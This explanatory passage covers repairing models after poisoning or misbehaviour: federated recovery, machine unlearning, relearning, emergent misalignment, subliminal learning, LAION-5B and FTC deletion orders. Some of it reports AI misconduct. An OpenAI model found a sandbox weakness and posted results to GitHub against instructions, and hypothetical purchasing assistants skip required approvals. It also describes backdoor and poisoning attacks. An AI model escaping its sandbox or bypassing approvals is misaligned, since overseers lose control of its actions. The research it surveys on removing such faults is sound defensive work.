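A major drawback of FedRecover is the amount of history it stores. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would require about 100 terabytes for a small image-recognition network. They consider this acceptable for a data center, especially since ordinary hard disks are sufficient. Storage is a much bigger problem for language models. If each update contained 7 billion two-byte numbers, the same number of clients and rounds would require 1.4 million terabytes.

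Crab's selection would reduce that by a little more than half. FAUN needs only the last ten updates from each malicious client, but those clients can't be identified in advance, so the server has to keep the last ten from every client. In a 200-round training run, that is only a twentieth of the full history. Training a small set of additional weights and leaving the rest of the model fixed would also save space, because each update would be much smaller.

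Stored updates can also reveal information about the data used to compute them, which weakens the main reason for using federated learning. Cao and colleagues reply that an attacker who breaks into the server before training begins can read the updates as they arrive, whether or not the server stores them, but they concede that storage adds a risk if the break-in happens after training. *PDLRecover* (2025) proposes a privacy-preserving form of recovery to address this kind of concern. An operator can also limit the risk by deleting old records, but then it can't use FedRecover on an attack that began before the remaining records start.

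Deletion can also leak information. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) studies a system in which the server publishes an updated classifier after every change. A malicious client submits changes whose effects it can calculate and observes how the classifier responds, both before and after someone else's deletion. It can use the difference to reconstruct what the server deleted and submit it again, which reverses the deletion. When the classifier's numbers were published at high precision, the attack recovered the label of the deleted example in every test. The attack needs a period in which no other client makes changes, so combining several changes before publishing a new classifier makes it harder. Publishing less precise numbers and checking that clients own the data they submit also help.

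An attacker can also misuse the repair procedure. Quan and Montana cite work showing that requests to delete data that were never in the training set can destroy a model's accuracy. *FedMUA* (2025) also finds that malicious deletion requests can harm the shared model. The updates behind these requests were much larger than normal ones, so the paper's defense shrinks unusually large updates. An attacker who knows about this defense might send smaller ones. A repair that the operator starts after detecting an attack doesn't depend on clients' requests, but *FedUP* (2025) warns that malicious clients could trigger it repeatedly so that training never settles.

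Removing several clients' influence in one recovery limits this problem. With FedRecover's default settings, each recovery takes 222 client rounds, so nine recoveries in a row would require almost as much client work as retraining the model for 2,000 rounds. An operator can run fewer recoveries by blocking suspicious clients immediately but waiting until it has several before repairing the model. Until then, the model in service still contains their influence, so waiting is reasonable for a slight loss of accuracy but not for a backdoor that someone could use to cause serious harm.

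## Machine unlearning as a way to remove one behavior from a model

A federated server receives a separate update from each client, so its operator can at least tell the contributions apart. A company that trains a model on its own servers usually can't, because each training step mixes many records and each later step builds on the result. If the model learned a bad behavior from some of those records, the company can retrain the whole model without them or try machine unlearning. Exact methods guarantee that the records' influence is gone, but the company has to adopt them before training begins. Approximate methods work on a finished model but usually offer no guarantee.

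### Retraining only the models that saw the bad data

*Exact unlearning* produces a model that could equally well have come from training without the deleted data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to do this called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. SISA divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates, and they answer questions by majority vote. Deleting a record requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

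Each shard is divided into smaller slices, which are added to its model's training data one at a time. The company saves a checkpoint before adding each slice, so it can restart training from the last checkpoint that the record had not influenced. For a single deletion, slicing reduces the retraining work by up to a third on average.

With 20 equal shards, removing one bad record takes about 5% of the computation of a full retraining, before any saving from slices. If K bad records fall into shards at random, each shard has a 0.95^K chance of containing none of them, so the company has to retrain 1 − 0.95^K of the shards on average.

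| Bad records | Average share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Sixty records can be a tiny fraction of a training set, but deleting that many means retraining almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the savings disappear once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards. More shards would raise that limit but leave each model with less data to learn from.

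The loss of accuracy depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public data made such losses much smaller.

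Those results date from 2019, but researchers still use the method. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies it to removing a whole category from an image classifier. The method would be poorly suited to a chatbot, because the company would have to train 20 language models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them for every answer.

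Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who withdraw their personal data, and they deliberately set poisoning aside. Removing a bad behavior is harder because SISA's models vote on each output. If only one of 20 models has a backdoor, retraining that model takes little computation, but the other 19 already outvote it and users never see the behavior. By the time a behavior regularly wins the vote, about half the models probably have it, and repairing them takes about half the computation of a full retraining.

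A company can improve its odds by grouping the records that people are most likely to withdraw, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest, instead of dividing the data at random. A company worried about poisoning could similarly put its least trusted sources into a few shards. Such grouping wouldn't have helped with the purchasing assistants, because the clicks that caused their habit came from buyers throughout the company.

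### Adjusting a finished language model

*Approximate unlearning* changes the weights of an already trained model. The developer prepares a *forget set* of examples of what the model should lose and a *retain set* of examples of what it should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) points out that neither set has to come from the original training data if the aim is to remove an ability. For example, a developer can collect texts about dangerous biology without knowing which of the billions of pages in the training data the model learned the subject from.

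A typical method, GradDiff, trains the model to minimize

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Each term on the right is the model's average loss on one of the sets. The loss on a single word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct word. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the loss rises from 0.69 to 4.6. Because the first term has a minus sign, training makes the correct words in the forget set less likely, while the second term keeps those in the retain set likely.

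Because −ln p has no upper limit, training can keep reducing L by making the forget set less likely, long after the model has stopped giving useful answers about it. This disturbs weights that other abilities depend on. The retain term counteracts the damage, but only for abilities that the retain set covers. A related method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every next word the same probability on forget examples, which at least gives the training an end point.

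Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. RMU trains the model so that activations at certain layers move toward a random direction on forget examples but stay nearly the same on retain examples. The later layers then receive something close to noise when a conversation turns to the forbidden subject.

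None of these three methods guarantees that the ability is gone from the weights. They only let the developer report how the model did on the tests the developer ran. SISA does guarantee that the influence of particular records is removed, but a model can learn the same behavior from other records that nobody deleted.

### When nobody has found all the bad data

Missed records are normal after an attack, since a company that checks a sample of its data will find only some of the poisoned records. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* and tested how much of the bad data a developer has to find. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a white-patch backdoor like the one in the FedRecover tests. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

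Full retraining without the identified images didn't help at all until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned images. The remaining images, as few as about 100, were enough to plant the backdoor again. SISA has the same weakness because it retrains on whatever the developer has left in the shards. FedRecover tolerated missed attackers better, probably helped by a filter that ordinary central training lacks.

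One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), did remove the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points. SSD measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on the identified bad data and on the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights for which the ratio of the first to the second is unusually high. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later introduced a version that reduced the average accuracy loss in its own tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

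SSD failed completely on a different fault, in which Goel and colleagues had swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog images. The backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, some with ratios around 800, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many weights, none with a ratio as high as 200. A link between a white patch and a category is easy to remove because it has little to do with the network's other behavior. Habits such as flattery or skipping approvals are probably more like the cat-dog confusion than the backdoor, though these experiments tested only image classifiers.

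Unlearning can fail even when every bad record has been found. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods with every poisoned record identified and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method matched full retraining across the attacks they tried.

In one test, 750 poisoned images reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.67%, and retraining without them gave 89.24%. Continuing to train the poisoned network on the clean images reached 87.71%, which recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. A method called SCRUB reached 85.48%. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do badly on the poisoned images, reduced its accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing.

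Continued training seemed to work well for little computation in that test, but it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues also poisoned GPT-2, an early language model, so that it misjudged film reviews containing a trigger word such as "Disney". None of the methods they tried on GPT-2 removed the fault completely.

Experiments on simpler models support two explanations for why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned data move the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data, so undoing the change takes more steps. Poisoned data also move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affect. For example, training on even a large number of reviews that never mention Disney does little to change how the model treats the word.

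Both studies are old and used small models, but later work has not overturned their findings. *MUBox* (2025) again gave unlearning methods all the poisoned data and found that success varied widely with the kind of attack. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

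### How little training brings an ability back

An ability that seems to be gone can return after a little more training, which researchers call *relearning*. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. The model originally answered 64.8% of a set of questions about hazardous biology correctly. Unlearning by gradient ascent reduced this to 38.9%. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights on 100 further examples from the same field, and after 25 training steps the score rose to 61.0%.

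A hundred examples can't teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The paper's own method, LOCUS, slowed the recovery but didn't stop it. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model scored 58.4% and the gradient ascent model scored 64.5%.

RMU does no better in recent tests. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a modest amount of relearning to versions of Llama-3.1-8B treated with different unlearning methods. Accuracy on the forgotten subjects rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. Some other methods appeared to resist relearning only because they had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer do much.

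The new training doesn't have to cover the forgotten subject to restore it. Łucki (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples to recover most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) discusses a case in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel could reproduce it after training on descriptions of the characters. The paper attributes much of this effect to similar sentence structure. Training on examples structured like the forgotten ones changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten ones, even if the subject is different.

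Ordinary training revived the backdoor after FedCARE's unlearning step. In a fleet that keeps learning, harmless customer conversations could undo a repair in a similar way, so the company has to repeat its tests after every update.

Relearning tests can also exaggerate how much of the forgotten material remains in a model. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the complete forget set, and even its own method, which had scored best beforehand, did worse afterward. But that training would teach the material even to a model that had never seen it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by also applying the same relearning to a model trained without the forget set. Relearning made the forgotten text much easier to extract from a model unlearned with ordinary RMU. When the model was instead unlearned with a method called NPO, combined with the paper's own way of updating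 the weights, the text stayed nearly as hard to extract as it was from the model trained without the forget set.

### Removing an ability so that it stays away

An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps explain why abilities come back so easily. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second, "clean" model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the clean model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the clean one. Its weights still held much of what it needed for Korean, even though its behavior had changed.

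They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the clean model. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. Training one model to copy another's outputs in this way is called *distillation*. A student with random weights has only the outputs to learn from, so it doesn't pick up an ability that the teacher never displays. (It can pick up other traits of the teacher.)

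A developer has no clean model to copy, but it can suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method and then distill the result into a fresh model. This made relearning much slower in tests on language and arithmetic. It also amounts to training a new model, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN

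Here θ_old denotes the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. A higher α slows relearning but increases the computation needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining did. This is a modest saving, but the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

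Developers can also prepare for removal during the original training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which weights each piece of data can change, so that an ability develops in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and tested the new version by removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia.

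The researchers reserved some of the weights for biology. Training on articles labeled as biology could change only those weights. When training on articles that were clearly about something else, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole network as usual on articles with no clear label. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

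The model then needed 92 million tokens (pieces of words) of biology text to return to normal performance on biology, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. A model trained without any data on biology or neighboring subjects also needed 92 million, so on this test deleting the reserved weights worked as well as never teaching the subject.

The method also works better than filtering when some biology articles go unlabeled, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in biology, those articles mostly change the reserved weights too. Among models of 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models. These models are tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, so it is uncertain whether that trend continues.

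*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to models that already consist of separable parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The method adds training that stores hazardous knowledge only in designated experts and trains the other experts on ordinary text without the designated ones. The developer can then remove the designated experts.

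All of these training methods require the developer to choose what to confine before removing it. OpenAI had not set aside weights for flattery before its April 2025 update. However, a developer could instead reserve weights for a source of data it doesn't fully trust, such as users' clicks, and switch those weights off if the model started to misbehave. The experiments on biology suggest that this might work, but they tested knowledge of a subject, and the effect of clicks on a model's manner may be harder to separate.

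### Removing a disposition

Most unlearning research is about knowledge, but many faults in deployed agents are *dispositions*, or tendencies to act in a certain way. For example, a purchasing assistant might place large orders without a manager's approval. Deleting its knowledge of the payment system would stop this, but it would also leave the assistant unable to place orders that a manager has approved.

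Removing knowledge and correcting a disposition also have different standards for success. If a developer removes knowledge of how to make a weapon, even a determined expert should not be able to get it out of the model. A developer who corrects a disposition mainly needs the model to behave well in all the situations it will meet. Almost any model can be trained to behave badly, so the corrected model should be compared with one that never had the fault. Some researchers nevertheless apply the same tests to both. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to remove toxic language, then fine-tunes the corrected model on 10 examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retain set to see whether the toxicity returns.

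The most detailed evidence on dispositions comes from *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behavior that appears after narrow training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes its discovery in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. The models began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task. A developer that saves checkpoints during fine-tuning can therefore often return to a slightly earlier one that lacks the misalignment but keeps most of the new skill.

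If no suitable checkpoint exists, the developer can fine-tune the model on good examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 kinds of bad training data with 12 kinds of good data in three open models. Misalignment was low after most combinations, even when the good data had nothing to do with the original cause. This would let an operator correct the model before finding out what had gone wrong.

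A difference as superficial as answer length can make a correction look faster and more durable than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to correct the model, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid correction disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. This renewed misalignment doesn't prove that the first round left a trace, because the original model had been just as easy to misalign.

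Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traces of misalignment remain after corrective training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

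That is a large improvement on the uncorrected model. But if the 0.41% rate applied to ordinary coding requests, which the experiment did not test, a service handling a million of them a day would still produce about 4,100 misaligned answers daily. By the rule of thumb for staged releases, a tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one misaligned answer, and every prompt would have to contain the right cue.

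The effects of bad examples can also go unnoticed when the examples are mixed with good data from the start of training, which is the more likely situation for a company that pools its agents' records. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20% insecure code. Less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the coding instruction was added. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when the prompt described being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described being bored on a fishing trip.

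A third experiment bears on Grok's outburst in July 2025. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it to be a malicious assistant. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, is meant to make the model connect the bad behavior with the instruction instead of adopting it generally. The model did behave well without the instruction. But it was especially misaligned when given a different instruction, which closely resembled the passage about political correctness that xAI had blamed for the outburst. The same words had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the model's weights.

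### How developers check that something is gone

The simplest check is to test the model on the forget set, the data it is supposed to forget. A low score doesn't prove that the data's influence is gone, and a model can score well on data it never saw. For example, a model trained without a few ordinary photographs of cats will still recognize them as cats. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore compare each unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data.

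Privacy researchers often use a *membership inference* test, which guesses whether a record was part of the training data. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they have trained on, so the test looks for losses below a chosen threshold. Most of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues examined did well on this test. To find out whether it was missing something, they added faint random noise to some training images before training and kept a record of the noise. After unlearning those images, they calculated

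I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

for each one. Here ξ is the noise added to the image, ε is its standard deviation, and g shows how the model's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The angle brackets measure how well the two patterns line up. If the model has no trace of the noise, I averages zero over many images. A higher average means that the noise is still influencing the model.

None of the methods removed this influence completely, so an auditor using only the standard test would have reached the wrong conclusion. A company could plant similar markers in its own data before training and use them to check whether a later deletion worked. But a marker's disappearance shows only that one kind of trace is gone, so the behavior itself needs separate tests.

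Behavioral tests can miss a remaining ability, however good the questions are. Questions alone could hardly have distinguished Lee and colleagues' bilingual model from the clean one. To detect the difference, a tester has to change the weights and compare how quickly the ability returns in each model. This is rarely possible for a large commercial model, because training a clean version takes as much compute as the full retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. Developers can instead test the method on small models and hope that the result carries over to large ones.

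Testing for a disposition also requires prompts that resemble the bad training in subject, format and wording. For the purchasing assistants, that means urgent orders, impatient buyers and the forms on which the habit developed. A tester who doesn't know what caused the fault has to guess at these cues, which is a good reason to investigate the cause even when unrelated good examples seem to have fixed the behavior.

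Developers usually measure side effects by checking the model's performance on the retain set and on general tests. Removing hazardous knowledge with UNDO lowered a small Gemma model's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect the score fell because they used too little data to repair the model. Shilov and colleagues' method requires more computation instead, slowing training on general subjects by 6%.

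As with the regression tests for driving software, an average score isn't enough. An assistant trained to stop skipping approvals might start asking a manager to approve every $20 order. So the company should test orders just below the $5,000 limit as well as above it, and count unnecessary requests for approval along with missing ones.

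## Copies and descendants that the developer cannot reach

A developer can retrain, unlearn or roll back only the copies of a model that it controls. Anyone who has downloaded the weights still has the old version. Someone may also have trained a new model on the old one's outputs, and that model can acquire the old one's faults even if its owner checked the training data carefully.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

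In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in their main experiments, but van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated part of the work on open-weight models using the original code (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

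Researchers gave a model a system prompt saying, for example, that it loved pandas and thought about them all the time. This model, the *teacher*, then continued 30,000 short lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on these replies without the system prompt, then asked it about its favorite animal. They trained a control student the same way on numbers from a model with no special prompt.

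Student models often came to prefer the teacher's animal, and preferences for politicians transferred even more strongly. When the teacher's prompt named Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier trained on the numbers could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's from the control's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

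The effect was weaker when the teacher continued chess openings instead of lists of numbers, and it was almost absent in the Ministral model. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal.

Whether a student picks up its teacher's preference also depends on how the student's owner trains it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights, and concluded that it was a quirk of LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that full training can also pass on the preference but needs more data. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully trained student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with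 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA adapter. With 500,000 lists, full training passed on the preference strongly too. A company that trains one student on a dataset and finds nothing wrong therefore can't assume that the data are safe for other training methods.

Another result from Nief and colleagues has held up better. They trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place. In the strongest case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt but only 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A tester who used the wrong system prompt could easily miss the trait.

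### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud, Le and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models that had started from different weights, and they gave a mathematical reason. In simplified form, let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one training step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

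s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying s by d gives η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. A different model has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies. Even with a shared start, the result concerns the direction of the step and doesn't ensure that the trait will show.

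In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of models whose trait comes from a prompt. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, which affects both the numbers it chooses and its opinion of animals. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns a similar shift, which has the same effect on its opinions because the two share a base model. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

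A shared start helps but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teachers and students had in common. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much those students had gained over their own controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
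|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models were very small, and the traits were simple preferences. Tang and colleagues also tried distillation in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, so using an unrelated teacher isn't a reliable safeguard. Ordinary prose can also carry preferences between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues cite work attributing this to faint traces of meaning that survive filtering.

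### What correcting the teacher leaves behind

Harmful behavior can spread in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used teacher models that had learned to give bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sports. The teachers answered harmless prompts, and another model removed every answer that looked misaligned. Student models trained on the remaining answers were misaligned on 57.6% of test questions, compared with 83.3% for the teachers and 6.7% for the original model. The filter may have missed some subtle bad advice, but the students' rate was still 25.6% when the teachers answered only math problems, which leave little room for it.

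Filtering by content removes examples in which the bad behavior is visible. Every remaining example still reflects how the teacher chooses words or numbers, and the student learns from that.

Suppose the company with the purchasing assistants deletes every transcript in which an assistant skipped an approval, then trains its cheaper model on the rest. The new model may still learn to skip approvals if it started from the same weights as the assistants, though nobody has tested this case. Correcting the assistants later changes neither the new model nor the saved transcripts, so any model trained on those transcripts afterward could learn the habit too. The company would have to discard the transcripts and have the corrected assistants produce new ones.

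The developer would also have to correct the new model directly. This is often possible, since training with a well-behaved teacher brought misaligned students close to their original level in the same experiments, but only someone who holds the student's weights can do it.

### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

The nonprofit LAION openly released LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion captioned links to web images, for training image models. On 19 December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the index contained links to child sexual abuse images. According to LAION (2024), the report counted 1,008 such links that still worked. LAION took down the dataset and all the derivatives it could reach, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

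In August 2024 LAION released a new version without 2,236 suspect links, many of them probably dead. People with the old index can compare it with the new one and delete the links that LAION removed. They can't tell from the comparison which links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of others.

However, anyone who had trained a model on LAION-5B had downloaded the images as well as the links. According to the Stanford report, quoted by 404 Media, a copy with images downloaded even in late 2023 would include thousands of illegal ones. LAION could help the owners of such copies find the illegal images but couldn't force them to search.

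Cleaning the index also had no effect on existing models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway ML removed it on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. Thiel had identified the model as the most popular for generating explicit images, and wanted such "tainted models" withdrawn.

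By then the model had spread well beyond Runway's page. Fortune (2023) had reported that other applications and tools were built around it. After the removal, one user uploaded a mirror, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes as unaffiliated with Runway. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* links to an exact copy of the original file, kept for testing old software. Apple's converted version, *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, also stayed online well after the takedown. The removal did make the model less convenient to use, because programs that loaded it from Runway's page needed a new address.

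Retraining without the illegal images might not have fixed the model either. According to the Stanford report, those images probably influenced its output, but the model could also combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sex. LAION's stricter new version of the dataset therefore seems more useful for retraining, because it leaves out most sexual images, including legal ones.

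### A training method that OpenAI could not take back

An idea is even harder to withdraw than a file. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which it called PowerCool. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then submitted the method as pull request 287.

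OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. That model found the request and built on its method.

OpenAI later paused the model and restored limited access with new safeguards, but these steps did not affect what the other contestants had learned. Nobody needed to undo the spread because PowerCool is a useful technique, but a method for attacking computers could have spread in the same way. OpenAI was also lucky that contestants gave credit, because someone who used PowerCool in a private project would have left no public record of it.

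### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can make a company delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this in its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept their photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

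Everalbum had to delete the photos and, within 90 days, any "Affected Work Product". This term covers models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024), so the company couldn't keep a model by arguing that the photos had barely changed it. Deleting the whole model also avoids having to prove that an unlearning method has worked, but it loses everything else the model had learned.

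In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had deleted the models. Mintz takes this as evidence that such orders lead to real deletions. The report is fairly good evidence, because lying to the FTC would be risky, but it is the company's own account and doesn't establish whether anyone outside the company had a copy.

The FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms in 2019, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. It has used the remedy several times since Everalbum, and Locke Lord (2024) lists orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode and the software company Avast. A settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required the deletion of any affected models even though the FTC had not alleged that the company trained any, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion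 of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

These orders bind the companies that agreed to them. If another company has already trained a student on an affected model's outputs, the FTC would probably need a separate case against that company, and it would be harder to argue that the student was developed with the original users' data.

### Tracing the descendants

To find every model with an inherited fault, an investigator would need to know each model's parent, what data it learned from, which models generated that data, and who had downloaded copies. Of these, the records of parents are the most complete in 2026. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in a field called base_model, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used such information to study family trees among 1.86 million models. One tree, starting from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 models in five generations.

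*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no record of their parent model. The written descriptions fill only some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) extracted the names of other models from these descriptions and found the correct parent in 54.3% of test cases. Records can also conflict. According to the model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5, its training continued from version 1.2, but the archive's page lists version 1.4 as its parent.

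Researchers can try to infer descent from the models themselves. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared images from 18 related and unrelated generators, and its estimates of relatedness had a correlation of only 0.46 with the documented family tree. These estimates might help an investigator decide where to look first, but they are too weak to justify withdrawing a model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) adds that methods relying only on outputs don't show which of two related models is the parent.

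An investigator can identify exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But any change to the file changes its hash. The Stable Diffusion archive offers the original file and a version that stores its numbers less precisely, and a search for the original's hash would find only the original.

Student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, are the hardest to trace. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. A student's page can therefore list its parent correctly without mentioning its teacher. Comparing weights might show that the student and teacher share a base model, but many models that never learned from that teacher share it too.

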